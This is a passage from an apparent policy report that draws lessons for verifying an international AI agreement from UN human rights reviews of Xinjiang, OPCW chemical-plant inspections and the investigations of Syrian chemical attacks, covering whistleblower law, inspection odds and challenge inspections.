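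Very little evidence could come openly from inside China, so most of it came from people abroad. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *Concluding observations on the combined fourteenth to seventeenth periodic reports of China* (2018) cites reports that no organisation working against racial discrimination was registered in mainland China. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Civil Society Submission to UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2018) described surveillance using "big data analytics" and said that the government had forced hundreds of thousands of people into "re-education" camps. The researcher Adrian Zenz had collected 73 government tenders for building and equipping such camps, and Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, had located camps using public documents and satellite photographs. Official statistics also helped. DW's *1 million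 Uighurs in Chinese 'internment camps'* (2018) reported that 21 percent of all arrests in China in 2017 took place in Xinjiang, which has less than 2 percent of the population.

The number of detainees was the weakest part of the case. According to the official summary by UN Geneva (2018), committee member Gay McDougall told the hearing on 10 August of estimates that upwards of a million people were in "counter-extremism centres" and another two million in "re-education camps". Her figures appear to have come from Chinese Human Rights Defenders, which had extrapolated from interviews about eight villages. The committee was more careful in its written observations. In a passage quoted by China Digital Times, it gave a range from tens of thousands to upwards of a million and regretted the lack of official data.

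China denied nearly all of the allegations. Human Rights in China reported that Hu Lianhe, a member of the Chinese delegation, told the committee that there was no arbitrary detention in Xinjiang and that the "so-called re-education centers" did not exist. The delegation said there were vocational training centres for people who had committed minor offences. One committee member complained that most of the answers were very defensive. The chair stressed that the committee was not a tribunal. It could say publicly that it was alarmed and ask China to stop detaining people without charge, but it had no means of finding out whose account was true.

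Two months later the regional government amended its rules to authorise the centres, and Chinese officials began to defend the centres publicly as job training. The review and the press coverage around it probably contributed to this change, though nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much.

The most important leaked documents came out after the review. In November 2019 journalists published internal bulletins about a police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined information from checkpoints, phones and cameras and flagged people for investigation. According to one bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps. Human Rights Watch had by then obtained a copy of the police app connected to the system. Its analysis of the code showed that the authorities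 treated behavior such as using too much electricity as suspicious.

This matters for commitment D, the promise to refrain from a prohibited use. Satellite photographs could show that the camps existed, but showing that a computer system had helped choose the people sent there required files and software from inside the police.

The UN human rights office published its own assessment on 31 August 2022. The office had interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been held or had worked in the facilities, and compared their accounts with satellite images, official papers and leaked files. It concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It could not confirm how many people China had detained. China dismissed the assessment as disinformation. That October the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments,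 voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the assessment.

The evidence from 2018 had therefore held up on the main point, that people were being detained en masse without proper trial. Outsiders had verified this without the state's cooperation. However, the UN took four years to reach a formal conclusion, and camps are much easier to photograph than most of the conduct an AI agreement would cover.

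### Employees of AI developers

Outside evidence is useful to a monitor when people know the facts, can pass them on safely, and can take them to a body that is obliged to deal with them. Employees of AI developers clearly know many of the relevant facts. A training run large enough to fall under commitment A needs engineers, data-centre staff and managers who approve the cost, so at least dozens of people would know about an undeclared one. Fewer would know that a company had ignored the results of a dangerous-capability test under commitment B, but the people who ran the test would.

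It is less clear whether employees could speak safely. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Ordinary American whistleblower law offers them limited help because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking a law.

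California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data-centre technician who noticed an undeclared training run would probably have to rely on ordinary law.

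The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It comes close to imposing a duty to listen, because national authorities must follow up a report and tell the person who made it what they have done within three months, or six in complicated cases. But the directive does not protect the disclosure of classified information, and the AI Act does not apply to military systems, so neither would help much with a military version of commitment D. The directive would also do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose employer dismissed them under American law.

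Both laws were written for domestic or European regulators, and neither gives employees a clear right to take evidence to an international AI monitor. An agreement could name the monitor as a protected recipient and require each government to make breaches of the agreement illegal under its own law, so that ordinary whistleblower law would also apply. It could also adopt the Optional Protocol's protection for people whose information turns out to be false. That would encourage people with incomplete knowledge to come forward, but it would also lead to more mistaken and malicious reports. The monitor would have to check reports before acting on them, especially since training logs are easy to forge.

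Even then, the protection would be very uneven between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. China's counter-espionage law, which the government widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, so a Chinese engineer who gave a training log to an international body could face prosecution as a spy. Americans who disclosed classified military work would also risk prison, but those at commercial developers have far more freedom to talk to journalists, lawyers and regulators. A monitor that relied on insiders would probably catch more American violations than Chinese ones even if both sides cheated equally, which would give American negotiators good reason to object.

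### People harmed by AI systems

People harmed by an AI system often don't know they have anything to report. An applicant who is refused a loan may never learn that a model scored the application, and the victim of a cyberattack usually cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. In the European Union, those who do find out can complain to a national authority if they believe someone has broken the AI Act. Complaining to the UN committees is harder, because they hear complaints only against states. Someone harmed by a company's product would first have to try the national courts, then argue to a committee that the government had failed to protect them. The UC Irvine International Justice Clinic's *Advancing Digital Rights through UN Treaty Body Litigation* (2022) describes a project to bring more complaints about digital technology to the committees, partly so that governments and technology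 companies could use the resulting decisions as guidance.

A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that nothing is wrong. In its 2018 observations on China, the racial discrimination committee noted that few complaints may mean that people do not know their rights, do not trust the courts or fear reprisals. Likewise, if an incident register under commitment C contained no reports from the public, the monitor would have to find out whether the people affected knew the register existed and could recognise an AI incident when it happened to them.

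## Declarations and routine inspections of chemical plants

Unlike the committee that reviewed China's conduct in Xinjiang, which worked from documents and could not visit, OPCW inspectors go to the site with a legal right of entry and the government's own list of what they should find there. The OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial sites. Most of the others concerned munitions dating from 1946 or earlier.

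### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors compared each declared inventory with what was in the bunkers, and then monitored the destruction plants while they were running. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the declared weapons, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The whole effort took 26 years, according to *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025). States had also declared 97 factories for making chemical weapons, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses.

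This result is far more measurable than any that a human rights committee can show, but it covers only what states declared. In January 2016, for example, the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed its declared weapons, though it could never verify that the declaration was complete.

Destruction is also unusually easy to check. Inspectors know the starting quantity and can count down to zero, and the owner has usually decided to give the weapons up. Industry inspections have no end point, because thousands of plants have lawful uses for chemicals or equipment that could also produce weapons, and inspectors have to keep confirming that nobody is misusing them. Monitoring AI would be more like industry inspections, because most large training runs would be legal.

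### Schedules and thresholds

Under the convention's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose, such as poisoning people, whether or not the convention lists it. Inspectors cannot visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so the convention uses three lists, called schedules, to help decide which plants a government must declare. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities. A residual class covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals on none of the lists.

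The convention's Verification Annex sets the thresholds, which apply to amounts per year.

| Class | Examples | A state must declare a plant above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Any production for protective purposes; 100 grams for research or medicine | Same as for declaration |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
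| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Ordinary organic chemicals | Many solvents, dyes and ingredients of medicines | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because many nerve and blister agents contain these elements, and a plant that already handles such chemicals is probably easier to convert to weapons production. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. A country may also have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, whatever the purpose.

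The OPCW reports that states had 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were large enough to inspect. Ordinary plants made up 88 percent of those 5,072. The gap between the thresholds for declaration and inspection matters most for Schedule 2, where inspectors could visit only 229 of 457 declared sites. Commitment A, defined earlier, has a single compute threshold. Using a lower threshold for notification and a higher one for inspection would let a monitor learn about more training runs than it has the staff to examine.

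### What governments declare

Companies report to a national authority, which combines their figures and sends them to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes the legal duty to declare the relevant chemicals and facilities every year. States report on the previous year by the end of March, and for scheduled chemicals they also declare what they expect to do in the year ahead. Britain, for example, sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its 2026 forecast for Schedule 1 facilities in August 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

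States are more punctual with their declarations than they are under the human rights treaties, but in 2024 only 76 of the 102 states that declared past activities did so on time.

OPCW staff check each declaration for internal consistency and compare it with earlier ones. They can also compare two governments' accounts of the same shipment, since both the exporter and the importer have to report it. In 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, or 70 percent, showed a discrepancy. Most of these probably have ordinary causes, such as a cargo that left in December and arrived in January. But with so many discrepancies, it would be hard for staff to pick out one caused by a diverted shipment. Any AI agreement that compared sellers' and buyers' records of AI chips would need common definitions and dates to avoid the same problem.

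### From selection to report

An ordinary plant that makes a few hundred tonnes of a pesticide ingredient a year is one of thousands that enter a partly random selection for inspection. Inspection officials told the OPCW's working group on AI that the selection takes account of the plant's risk profile, product type, location and time since the last visit (*Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025).

The government gets at least 120 hours' (five days') notice before the inspection team reaches the plant, or at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site. In five days, a plant could stop a process and tidy its paperwork, but removing every trace of a chemical from pipes, seals and drains is harder.

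Government escorts meet the inspectors when they enter the country and accompany them to the plant. Managers give a briefing of up to three hours on the layout, processes and safety rules. The inspectors then walk through the plant, looking for things that the declared product would not explain, such as unusually corrosion-resistant reactors, heavy ventilation or protective gear suited to something much more poisonous. They also compare production logs and stock records with the declaration, and ask staff about anything that doesn't fit. They have 24 hours at an ordinary plant unless both sides agree to more, compared with 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site.

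Within a day of finishing an inspection, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the hosts. It has ten days to write a factual report, and the government may attach comments. The report stays confidential. If the report contains an "uncertainty", the convention's term for an open question about compliance, the Director-General asks the government to explain. If the explanation does not settle the question, the Director-General takes it to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.

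In 2024 the 200 industry inspections produced no uncertainties. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three more turned out to be at plants that were not inspectable, because of errors in their declarations. The inspections therefore did a good deal to correct declarations, whether or not they also deterred cheating.

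Routine inspections depend on companies letting the inspectors in. NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says Indian law makes it an offence to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection. India had received 393 industry inspections by November 2024. Australia had no comparable national law for its prisons when the UN torture prevention team arrived in 2022.

### Sampling and laboratories

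The inspectors may ask for a sample from a reactor, a storage tank or a waste stream. Usually the plant's own staff take it while the inspectors watch, and the host can keep a portion in case of a dispute. If they can, the inspectors analyse the sample on site with a portable instrument that combines a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different substances come out at different times. The mass spectrometer then breaks the molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. Software compares the timings and fragment patterns with a reference library to identify the substances. At the end of 2024 the OPCW's library had fragment patterns for 4,711 chemicals and timings for 4,624.

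A full analysis of a sample could reveal a company's recipe. The software can therefore run in a blinded mode, in which it displays only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention. The inspector can see whether a nerve agent or its breakdown products are present, but not which catalyst the company uses. A new agent missing from the library will not show up either. An AI monitor might want a similar tool, for instance software that reads a data centre's logs and reports only whether a training run exceeded the threshold, but both sides would have to trust that the software does only that.

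Inspectors rarely take samples at industrial sites. The OPCW's yearly figures for 2015 to 2024 add up to 55 inspections with sampling out of 1,923, or about 3 percent. There were none in 2021 or 2022 and six in 2024. In inspections without sampling, the inspectors relied on what they saw, read and heard.

If a sample has to leave the site, at least two designated laboratories in different places analyse it independently. At the end of 2024 there were 30 such laboratories in 25 countries for environmental samples and 18 in 14 countries for blood, urine and other biomedical samples. To earn and keep its status, an environmental laboratory has to take a proficiency test every year. The OPCW sends it samples, of soil or water for example, that contain small amounts of undisclosed chemicals, and the laboratory has about two weeks to identify them and document its evidence. The laboratory needs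 at least two A grades and a B over its last three tests. It fails a test if it reports a chemical that wasn't in the sample, which is sensible because a false positive could amount to accusing a country of making chemical weapons.

The United States does not let inspectors send samples collected on its soil to laboratories abroad. The Senate set this condition when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress put it into law the following year. Inspectors can still analyse samples on site, but they cannot get a second opinion on a doubtful one from a foreign laboratory. American legislators might well attach a similar condition to an AI agreement, for example by requiring that logs or model files stay in the country.

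### Why industry agreed

The chemical industry supported the convention even though foreign inspectors might take trade secrets or halt production. Companies from many countries publicly declared their support at a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in 1989, and the main American trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention.

The chemical industry supported the convention partly because it did not want the public to associate it with poison gas. It was also concerned about trade. Members of the convention may not trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals with non-members, and the American industry association warned that US companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. An AI agreement could copy this incentive by restricting chip sales to non-members, provided that the main chip-making countries joined.

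Trial inspections dealt with the practical worries. From the late 1980s, while negotiators were drafting the text, a number of governments ran mock inspections at working chemical plants, with company staff acting in their usual roles. Britain also practised short-notice inspections at its military sites. These exercises showed companies and officials which questions an inspector needed to ask, how long a visit would take and which documents companies could withhold. Governments fed the results back into the negotiations. AI developers and governments could start such trials now, since a mock inspection does not need a treaty.

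One product of this work was managed access, a set of rules that let inspectors check a site while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers from an office, cover equipment or displays, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals. It may also ask the team to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. These rules come from the part of the convention on challenge inspections, but a government may also apply them in a routine visit to an ordinary plant. In a challenge inspection, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way, because managed access would otherwise amount to a right to refuse.

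Confidentiality rules protect what inspectors have learned even after they go home. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the need to balance disclosing enough to demonstrate compliance with protecting the sensitive information that states provide. Staff classify documents at one of three levels, the highest being "highly protected". One of the eight countries that declared stockpiles asked for its own name to be classified at that level, so official reports still call it "a State Party", although outside researchers have long identified it as South Korea.

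Secrecy on this scale makes outside scrutiny nearly impossible. Anyone can read a human rights committee's concluding observations and judge their quality, but nobody outside the system can do that for an inspection report. The files also attract spies. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who it said had tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a nearby car. From October 2025 to March 2026 the organisation blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

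Industry does not always accept such arrangements. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might expose the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, and the treaty still has no inspectors. AI developers may resemble the drug companies more than the bulk chemical producers, because a competitor could use a good training method after hearing a short description of it but would learn far less from a glimpse of a reactor.

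### The chance of a visit

The probability that a plant receives at least one visit over several years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of a visit in one year and n is the number of years. The term (1 − p) is the chance of escaping a visit in a given year, and multiplying it by itself n times gives the chance of escaping every year. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. Spread evenly over about 5,000 plants, that makes p = 241 ÷ 5,000, or 4.8 percent. Over ten years the result is

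1 − (1 − 0.048)^10 ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent.

The current figure is lower. Inspections fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024, where they remained in 2025. With 5,072 inspectable plants, p is now 3.9 percent and the ten-year chance is 33 percent.

But the OPCW spreads its visits unevenly. The table below shows the number of inspections in 2025 and the number of plants at the end of 2024.

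| Class | Inspectable plants | Inspections in 2025 | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 99% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 21% | 91% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 24% |
| Ordinary plants | 4,441 | 130 | 2.9% | 26% |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 33% |

The ten-year column is based on a fresh random draw each year, which isn't quite how inspectors choose sites. They visit Schedule 1 facilities every two to four years, so the chance of a visit over ten years is effectively 100 percent. Among ordinary plants, they favour those they have not seen recently. If they never repeated a visit, they would reach 29 percent of these plants in ten years instead of 26, and would need 34 years to see them all.

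A plant's odds of being inspected also depend on the country it is in. The Verification Annex caps yearly inspections of Schedule 3 and ordinary plants in any one state at three plus 5 percent of the state's declared sites, or at 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight visits a year, which gives each site at most a 57 percent chance of being visited over ten years. With 1,000 sites, the cap is 20 visits and the chance falls to at most 18 percent. Plants in the countries with the largest chemical industries can therefore be the least likely to be inspected. A similar cap in an AI agreement would mostly benefit the United States and China.

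Concentrating visits on high-risk plants can help if inspectors can identify them reasonably well. Suppose they gave half of the 130 visits to the riskiest tenth of ordinary plants. The chance of a visit within ten years would rise to about 80 percent for those 444 plants and drop to 15 percent for the rest. Compared with an even spread at 26 percent, this would reach more violators as long as at least one in six of them was in the high-risk group. That seems a modest requirement, but a government that knew the criteria could put its illegal work in a plant that looked low-risk. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's head of verification, told the AI working group that members have not agreed on how to define risk. Every definition would send more inspectors to some countries than to others.

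The number of visits also depends on money. In their budget decision, member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India pressed for the return to 241 in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). By March 2026, the Director-General was warning that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries might prevent even the 210 inspections. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The human rights committees are also vulnerable to funding shortfalls.

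Inspections need few people. All the OPCW's missions in 2024, including those in Syria and Ukraine, took 3,530 inspector-days, about what 16 people could do if they spent every working day on site. That total excludes travel, preparation and report-writing, and the organisation has many more than 16 inspectors. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 of them attended training courses. An ordinary plant took about eight inspector-days and a Schedule 2 site about 18. If an AI agreement covered a few hundred large data centres, a staff of similar size could probably visit each of them at least once a year.

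### Visits and detection

An inspector can visit a plant and miss the violation, so to measure the chance of detection, p must be the yearly chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that the visit uncovers the violation. Nobody has measured the second probability for chemical plants. If it were 30 percent, the yearly chance of detection at an ordinary plant would be 0.029 × 0.3, or about 0.9 percent, and the ten-year chance would be 8 percent instead of 26 percent.

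A violation also has to last long enough for inspectors to find it. If a plant makes a banned chemical for three months and then goes back to pesticides, inspectors can catch it in production only during those months. After that, they have to rely on whatever residues and odd records remain. Because plants get five days' notice and inspectors take samples in about 3 percent of visits, a careful cheat would have a good chance of avoiding detection.

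A large programme would be harder to hide. If a government used five ordinary plants for ten years, inspectors would have about a 77 percent chance of visiting at least one of them, and each visit would be another opportunity for an employee to say something that raises suspicion. Even a small chance of a visit can deter cheating, because exposure would seriously harm a government. How much cheating this has deterred is unknown.

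For the same reasons, a year of clean results is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if inspectors had chosen their 200 plants in 2024 at random and could never miss a violation, finding none would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with violations at up to 1.5 percent of plants, or about 75 sites. Many years of clean results would narrow that range considerably, but only for plants on the list.

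### Undeclared sites and small quantities

An undeclared plant cannot be selected for routine inspection, so its p is zero and the formula gives zero for any number of years. Only a challenge inspection could take inspectors to such a site against the government's wishes, and no state has ever requested one.

Some states leave plants off the list without intending to cheat. Browne said that almost a third of member states have not passed the laws needed to carry out the convention, and that this has led to significant underreporting, including by countries with sizeable chemical industries. A government that can't compel its companies to report may not know what they make. States also disagree about whether to declare highly toxic drug ingredients and the factories that now use living cells or enzymes to make chemicals.

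The thresholds deliberately exclude small quantities. They made sense when the main worry was an army that needed thousands of tonnes, but a terrorist or an assassin needs very little. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The Director-General replied that any such use would breach the convention, whatever the source of the toxin. But epibatidine, which chemists have been able to synthesize since the 1990s, is on none of the schedules, and a laboratory making a few grams would be far below the 200-tonne threshold for ordinary plants.

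Advances in chemistry are widening this gap. Browne warned that new methods of synthesis could allow chemical warfare agents to be produced below the declaration thresholds. Clapham and Hotchkiss describe continuous flow equipment, which makes chemicals in a steady stream through small, movable units instead of in large batches. This equipment could also make hazardous organophosphorus compounds, the family that includes nerve agents. The compute threshold in commitment A would likewise miss dangerous work done below it.

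## Investigating a suspected chemical weapons violation

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. When Syria's government gassed its own citizens, other states set up special investigations instead. That government fell in December 2024, and OPCW inspectors have since been able to check their suspicions against buried barrels, bombs and paper files.

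### How a challenge inspection would work

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, whether or not the suspected breach has harmed it. The requesting state must name the site, explain its suspicion and supply the information behind it. It sends the request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.

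The accused government has no right to refuse the inspection. The Council can stop it, but only within 12 hours, and only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

It could still play for time. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of the Verification Annex, lets the host of an undeclared site dispute where the boundary of the inspected area should run. The host must bring the team to the boundary within 36 hours of landing. It can argue there for another 72 hours, and then it has to let the inspectors in. With the minimum notice, the longest lawful delay is therefore

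12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours

or five days, the same as the minimum notice for a routine visit to an ordinary plant. The difference is that inspectors spend the last three days at the fence, where they can film the traffic, take air and soil samples, and check departing lorries. They may not search people or private cars on the way out. That exemption matters little for a chemical reactor. At an undeclared data centre the chips would probably still be there after five days, but an engineer could have walked out with the training logs on a drive, or simply deleted them.

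Once inside, the team works under managed access and has 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. It sends in a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The Council then considers whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to help pay for the inspection.

### Why no state has requested one

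The OPCW has run many mock challenge inspections with its members, so lack of preparation does not explain why no state has requested a real one. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the longer states go without requesting an inspection, the harder it becomes to request one, because the first will attract more political and media attention and an inconclusive result would do more damage.

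An accuser also risks a negative result, which the accused will present as proof of innocence even though a team can miss a violation in 84 hours. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. One was a research centre at Barzah, which OPCW inspectors had visited the previous November without seeing any prohibited activity. Greengarden (2019) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. For governments that had already decided to strike, another clean report on Barzah would have made the bombing harder to justify.

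Short of a challenge inspection, a state can ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or raise the matter privately. The United States held talks with Myanmar about a suspected leftover stockpile before making its concern public in 2019. A challenge inspection requires the accusing state to know where to look, and naming the site may reveal how its intelligence services found out.

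The political consequences of requesting a challenge inspection and the availability of alternatives probably explain most of why states don't request them. Deterrence may also play a part, since some states may comply because they know that inspectors could turn up anywhere, though this would be hard to observe. But if deterrence were the main reason, there should be few accusations, and there have been many. The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of doing so at Guantanamo Bay. Neither accuser requested an inspection.

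Copying the chemical weapons rules into an AI agreement would not ensure that anyone used them, even though they favour an accuser about as much as negotiators could have made them. A quota of inspections might work better. Under the New START nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's declared bases. Because a visit implied no accusation, they did so regularly until the pandemic.

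### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the convention, but it had asked for an investigation of earlier incidents, so a UN team was already in the country. The team confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention that September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. By mid-2014 other countries had removed the declared chemicals for destruction.

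The OPCW soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. In 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which interviewed Syrian officials, asked for documents and took samples at declared sites. Syria said, for example, that it had never used one declared facility to produce weapons, but samples and other evidence indicated that the facility had produced nerve agents or loaded them into munitions. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration in response to questions. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the team raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

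The team could show that the declaration was wrong but not where the missing weapons were. Meanwhile the attacks continued, some with chlorine, which Syria could lawfully own for treating water. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* observes that a government can give up its nerve agents under supervision and still wage chemical warfare with an industrial chemical. Commitment D, on prohibited uses of AI, has the same difficulty, because the model itself would usually be legal.

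### Three bodies to investigate attacks

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, created in 2014, established whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The mechanism blamed Syrian forces for four attacks, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two. Russia rejected the Khan Shaykhun finding. Between 24 October and 17 November 2017 it vetoed three attempts to extend the mechanism's mandate, so the mechanism closed.

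Supporters of attribution then moved the question to the OPCW. In June 2018 a special session of its Conference, in which every member state has a vote, gave OPCW staff authority to identify perpetrators in Syria. In its first report, published in April 2020, the new Investigation and Identification Team held the Syrian air force responsible for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. This was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member state of breaking the ban on using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In later reports, the team blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for a mustard attack on Marea in 2015.

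In response to the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to settle the questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Council.

### Building a case without access

Investigators rarely reached the scene of an attack in time. Khan Shaykhun was in rebel territory and too dangerous to visit, so they relied on samples that other people had collected and had to establish who had handled each one. Syria and Russia used the lack of a site visit to attack the findings. They also complained that inspectors had not gone, despite Syria's invitation, to the Shayrat air base, from which the United States said the attack had been launched. The Century Foundation, an American research institute, thought this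 second complaint might have more merit. Syria later refused to let the Investigation and Identification Team into the country.

The investigators' best evidence linking the government to the attacks was chemical. Syria's declaration of its stockpile was incomplete, but in 2014 the OPCW had kept samples from what was declared, including an ingredient of sarin. Laboratories could use these as a reference, comparing the impurities in that ingredient with those in samples from later attacks. They also looked for hexamine, which the Syrian programme added to its sarin and few other producers would have used. An AI monitor might benefit similarly from keeping records of declared models, though a user can disguise a model's output much more easily than a chemist can disguise the impurities in sarin.

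Investigators used other evidence to narrow down how the weapon had arrived. Metal fragments at Ltamenah matched a Syrian chemical bomb called the M4000. The investigators compared witnesses' accounts of aircraft, smells and symptoms with flight records, medical files and videos. For Douma, engineers simulated the fall of the gas cylinders to see whether it would produce the observed damage, and modelled how the chlorine would have spread through the building. The team drew on 70 samples and 66 witness statements in that case. It also tested other explanations, including the claim that someone had staged the attack.

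The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", meaning that the reliable evidence, taken together, would lead an ordinarily careful person to conclude that something happened. This is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal court would need to convict an officer. The lower standard seems reasonable for suspending a state's voting rights, and the OPCW passes its information to a separate UN body that prepares criminal cases. A monitor of AI commitments would need to set its standard before the first accusation, because afterwards each side would argue for the one that suited it.

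### The dispute over Douma

Investigators identified 43 people killed in the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018. Syria and Russia took control of the town soon afterwards, and the Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the site until two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attack had involved a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. It described two cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed, and judged that the damage was consistent with a fall from above.

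Two inspectors dissented. One, an engineer, had written an assessment that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would suggest a staged attack. The other complained that managers had removed important doubts from a draft of the mission's interim report. He pointed to low concentrations of chlorine-containing compounds in some samples and to symptoms that toxicologists had found hard to reconcile with chlorine. Their documents leaked in 2019, and Russia cited them as proof that the OPCW had manipulated the evidence.

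The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. The Director-General said the first inspector had played only a minor supporting role and had lacked access to much of the evidence, and that the second had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The OPCW also said three outside experts had independently studied the cylinders and supported the mission's conclusions. Critics, including José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, were unsatisfied and wanted the organisation to give the two inspectors a proper hearing.

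The later investigation makes the official account much more likely. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and it published its reasons for rejecting the staging theory. Anyone defending that theory has to explain how dozens of people died in one building as well as how the two cylinders got there. Still, the inspectors' doubts about the early evidence were not absurd, and the OPCW handled them badly. If the 2019 report had described the inspectors' objections and explained why they were overruled, the leak would have revealed little. AI evaluators also disagree about test results, and a body monitoring AI commitments could routinely publish minority opinions.

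### What inspectors found after Assad

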